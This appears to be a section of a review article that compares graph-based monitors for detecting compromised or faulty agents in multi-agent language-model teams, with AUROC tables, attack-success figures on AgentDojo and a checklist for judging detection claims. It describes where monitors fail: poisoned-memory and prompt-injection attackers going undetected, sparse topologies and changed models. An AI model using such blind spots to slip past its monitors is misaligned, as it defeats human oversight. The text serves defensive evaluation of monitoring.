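Yu, Jiang and colleagues trained G-Safeguard on synthetic tool attacks, following its official recipe. It scored 0.999 on attacks of that kind and 0.512 on Agent-SafetyBench, no better than guessing. After they retrained the same network on Agent-SafetyBench runs, it reached 0.695. The main problem was therefore the training examples, not the design.

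The table shows AUROC for each set. Qwen3Guard is a language model that filters harmful content, and the last two columns cover planted attackers.

| Detector | Agent-SafetyBench | R-Judge | AgentDojo | Commonsense | PoisonRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.574 | 0.572 | 0.431 | 0.417 | 0.669 |
| Language model as judge | 0.533 | 0.718 | 0.481 | 0.534 | 0.593 |
| BlindGuard | 0.456 | 0.278 | 0.584 | 0.788 | 0.592 |
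| XG-Guard | 0.485 | 0.788 | 0.366 | 0.880 | 0.396 |
| G-Safeguard, official recipe | 0.512 | 0.630 | 0.605 | 0.331 | 0.287 |
| G-Safeguard, retrained | 0.695 | 0.810 | 0.676 | 0.835 | 0.922 |
| FGLGuard | 0.726 | 0.895 | 0.680 | 0.883 | 0.944 |

BlindGuard and XG-Guard scored 0.788 and 0.880 on the planted commonsense attackers. These scores are close to the developers' own results, so Yu, Jiang and colleagues seem to have run both monitors properly. On Agent-SafetyBench, the monitors scored 0.456 and 0.485. With 400 test runs, neither score is clearly different from guessing.

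Yu, Jiang and colleagues attribute this failure to the agents in an unsafe team drifting together, so that none stands out. That probably explains much of it, but the test also didn't suit these two detectors. The detectors rank agents within one team, whereas the test compared the answering agents of different runs, so XG-Guard could have picked out the worst agent in every unsafe team and still scored badly.

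Not every monitor failed. XG-Guard scored 0.788 on R-Judge, only two points below the retrained G-Safeguard. But BlindGuard scored 0.278, so it usually ranked safe runs as more suspicious than unsafe ones.

Changing the agents' language model may be enough to make a detector fail. In Pan and colleagues' tests, XG-Guard had an AUROC of about 0.99 on PoisonRAG. When Yu, Jiang and colleagues used the same attack method on GPT-5-mini agents, XG-Guard's AUROC was 0.396.

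FGLGuard's lead deserves some caution, because its developers chose the tests. On Agent-SafetyBench, one language model provided the labels for both training and scoring, and its labels agreed only moderately with a second judge's. A detector could raise its score there by learning patterns in the labelling model's judgments. R-Judge avoids this problem because people labelled it, and FGLGuard led the retrained G-Safeguard there by more than eight points. On AgentDojo, where a program checks the outcome, the lead was 0.4 points. That test had only 47 runs, 18 of them unsafe, so an AUROC near 0.68 could easily be off by 15 points in either direction.

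It is also surprising that FGLGuard beat a detector trained on the pooled data by three points. Most of that lead could come from variation in training, since FGLGuard scored 0.704 instead of 0.726 in another experiment with the same kind of team but a single training run.

### The AgentDojo runs

Yu, Jiang and colleagues also let the monitor intervene while agents worked on AgentDojo, a benchmark with a simulated environment. They call these runs live, although the agents weren't working for real customers. ASR here means the share of attacks that reached their goal.

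FGLGuard lowered the attack success rate from 40.1 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 33 to 46) to 23.0 per cent (18 to 28). The intervals do not overlap, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. Nearly a quarter of the attacks still succeeded, and all of them used the same style of hidden instruction.

When they were not under attack, the agents completed 65.0 per cent of their tasks with FGLGuard and 57.5 per cent without it. A monitor that can only block or rewrite has no obvious way to make agents more capable, and the difference would be only three tasks if there were 40 in total, which fits the percentages. The experiment also used only one random seed. It showed no sign that FGLGuard harmed ordinary work, but it was too small to rule out a modest reduction in task completion.

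One of the detectors that the four operators trained separately reduced ASR to 15.9 per cent, well below FGLGuard's figure. Yu, Jiang and colleagues say that some of these detectors fired indiscriminately, and a monitor that blocks nearly everything will always have a low ASR.

### Team size, topology and language model

Yu, Jiang and colleagues reran all 2,000 Agent-SafetyBench tasks with teams of three to eight agents and retrained the detectors for each size. The last row of the table is calculated on the assumption that each possible arrow appears with probability 0.2.

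| Agents in the team | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGLGuard's AUROC | 0.550 | 0.726 | 0.693 | 0.775 | 0.770 | 0.784 |
| Chance that nobody writes to the answering agent | 64% | 51% | 41% | 33% | 26% | 21% |

In about half of the standard four-agent teams, then, no other agent wrote to the agent whose score counted, so the graph could add nothing. Detection improved as such cases became rarer, except for a dip at five agents.

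Results with fixed topologies fit the same explanation. AUROC was 0.874 in chains, 0.860 in trees and 0.880 in stars, compared with 0.704 in random graphs. In a one-way chain, for example, the last agent always has something to read. BlindGuard and XG-Guard scored between 0.439 and 0.519 in all three fixed topologies, so sparse random graphs were not the only cause of their poor results.

A detector trained on random graphs worked well on fixed topologies, with an AUROC of 0.804 to 0.849. Training on a fixed topology and testing on random graphs gave an AUROC of only 0.559 to 0.596. Developers should therefore train the detector on varied graphs if the connections between their agents may change.

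Switching the agents from GPT-5-nano to Qwen3-8B, an open model, lowered FGLGuard's AUROC from 0.726 to 0.637 on Agent-SafetyBench and from 0.883 to 0.731 on the planted commonsense attackers. Yu, Jiang and colleagues followed the same procedure as before, so they presumably retrained the detectors on Qwen's conversations. Qwen, the smaller model, wrote shorter and noisier messages, which would make attacks harder to recognise even for a detector trained on its conversations. A detector trained on GPT-5-nano's conversations and applied to Qwen without retraining could well have done worse.

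FGLGuard needs little compute. It has about half a million parameters and takes about 50 milliseconds per check on an ordinary processor, while the guards that use a language model took about 2.2 seconds and 1,500 tokens. Training takes a few minutes of processor time. Producing the labels may take more compute, since the model that judged the Agent-SafetyBench runs needed a graphics processor with 48 gigabytes of memory.

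FGLGuard was not compared with a simple classifier trained on the same text without the links. The study therefore shows that training on local data matters, but not how much the graph contributes.

### Natural faults in an escape room

*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison on faults that no attacker planted. It tested 25 detectors on a team of agents that solves puzzles in a simulated escape room. An observer picks the real clue from among fakes, a clue solver solves the maths or code problem in it, and an item manager uses the result to adjust an instrument. In the hardest rooms, a planner also chooses the order of the puzzles.

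Every step has a known right answer, so a program can label each action without a human or a language model. The agents ran on five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. The test data has 17,180 actions, of which just under 20 per cent are wrong.

The table shows AUROC across all actions, then the average of the AUROCs computed separately for seven kinds of action. XGBoost and random forest, which are ensembles of decision trees, used text embeddings, token counts and timings, but no graph.

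| Detector | Examples of errors in training | All actions | Average within each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | All available | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Random forest | All available | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| G-Safeguard | All available | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| G-Safeguard | 5 per cent | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 4 31B, a language model | Three in its prompt | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| DOMINANT | None | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| BlindGuard | None | 0.42 | 0.47 |

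Two standard classifiers beat G-Safeguard without using the links, which agrees with the study of tool-call records mentioned earlier. However, G-Safeguard lost only a few points when it had 5 per cent of the labelled errors, which is encouraging because labels are expensive.

The gap between the last two columns matters more than the ranking. Agents got the final instrument reading wrong 43 per cent of the time, but misjudged whether a puzzle was solved only 0.5 per cent of the time. A detector that gives every final reading a high score will therefore do well across all actions without recognising a single error. DOMINANT seems to have done something like this. It scored 0.70 across all actions, the best of the detectors trained only on normal actions, but averaged 0.45 within each kind of action, slightly worse than guessing. Gemma's average within each kind of action was higher than its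 score across all actions, and level with G-Safeguard's. These averages are rough because they give the rarest errors as much weight as the most common.

Even the scores within each kind of action probably overstate how well the classifier would do on a new run. Ma and colleagues split the data randomly by action, not by run, and the text for each action includes everything the agents wrote before it. Most test actions therefore have nearly the same text as an action in the training data. Errors also tend to follow one another, so a classifier could do well partly by recognising a run that had already gone wrong.

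BlindGuard's result of 0.42 may understate its performance. Ma and colleagues stored each agent's system prompt in its node and its written text in the links, but BlindGuard normally reads agents' replies from the nodes. If their version also read from the nodes, its input was prompts that hardly change between runs. The agents also have different jobs, so their messages differ from one another even when they are honest.

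When one error led to others, G-Safeguard found 17 per cent of the first errors in the chain, 64 per cent of the middle ones and 68 per cent of the last. XGBoost found 38 per cent of the first errors and about the same percentage of later ones. An operator who wants to stop a fault before it spreads needs to know the detection rate for first errors, which an overall score doesn't show.

Ma and colleagues have less at stake than the developers of a detector, because they propose a benchmark. But their paper appears to share two authors with *When Agents Go Rogue*, which proposes a rival to the graph detectors.

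### Recommender agents

*Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested G-Safeguard and BlindGuard on a team of agents much larger than the ones they were built for, and with a different structure. The team is a film recommender in which each of 100 users and each of 50 to 200 films has its own agent. User agents rate or rank films, and then both user and film agents update their memories. A quarter of the agents in each group were attackers.

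Hu and colleagues retrained G-Safeguard on labelled conversations from the recommender. They also replaced BlindGuard's encoder with one meant for agents with very different numbers of contacts, so they tested a variant of BlindGuard. They measured the share of honest agents whose memories had picked up the attackers' content, and reported the defence results as curves and descriptions, without a table of values.

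| Defence | User agents | Film agents |
|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | Less contamination in every setting | Almost no benefit in the most sparsely connected settings, and more as connections increased |
| BlindGuard | Moderately less contamination in most settings | Little benefit, except with the fewest films per user |

G-Safeguard therefore transferred fairly well after retraining, at least for user agents. Hu and colleagues suggest that BlindGuard struggled with film agents because some have many contacts and others few, while every user agent has the same number. If so, the new encoder did not solve the problem it was designed for. Part of the pattern for G-Safeguard may simply be that cutting some of an agent's links removes fewer routes when the agent has few links.

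The results come from one film data set, and a language model judged which agents were contaminated. Hu and colleagues say they still need to check that judge more fully and run significance tests over repeated runs, so small differences between settings may not be reliable. They also did not measure whether the recommendations stayed useful with a defence running. A guard that stops film agents from updating users' memories could reduce contamination but also make the recommendations worse.

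### Judging a claimed detection rate

These questions help readers judge how well a detection rate was measured. Even a well-measured rate is likely to be optimistic, because an attacker who knows how the monitor works will probably evade it more often than the fixed attacks in these tests did.

| Question | Why the answer matters |
|---|---|
| Did the training data come from the same source as the test data? | G-Safeguard scored 0.999 on familiar attacks and 0.512 on Agent-SafetyBench. |
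| Do parts of the same run appear in both? | The detector may recognise the run instead of the fault. |
| Does the test team resemble yours in size, roles, links and language model? | Each of these changed the results by several points or more. |
| Does one score cover a message, an agent or a whole run? | A monitor can recognise a bad run without finding the agent to repair. |
| Who or what supplied the labels? | A detector can learn the mistakes of the model that labelled its training data. |
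| How many bad cases did the test contain? | With 18 unsafe runs, a lead of a few points means nothing. |
| How did the researchers decide how many cases to flag? | Many tests use the true number of bad cases, which an operator never has. |
| What is the false-alarm rate on clean work, and how common were attacks? | Most flags can be wrong when attacks are rare. |
| What would a monitor score if it flagged nobody, or everybody? | High accuracy or a low ASR can come from either. |
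| How well does a classifier do on the same text without the links? | The graph may add nothing. |
| How often does the monitor catch the first error? | Later errors are easier to find, but the damage may already have spread. |
| Who ran the test? | Developers usually know how to get the best from their own method, but not from its rivals. |
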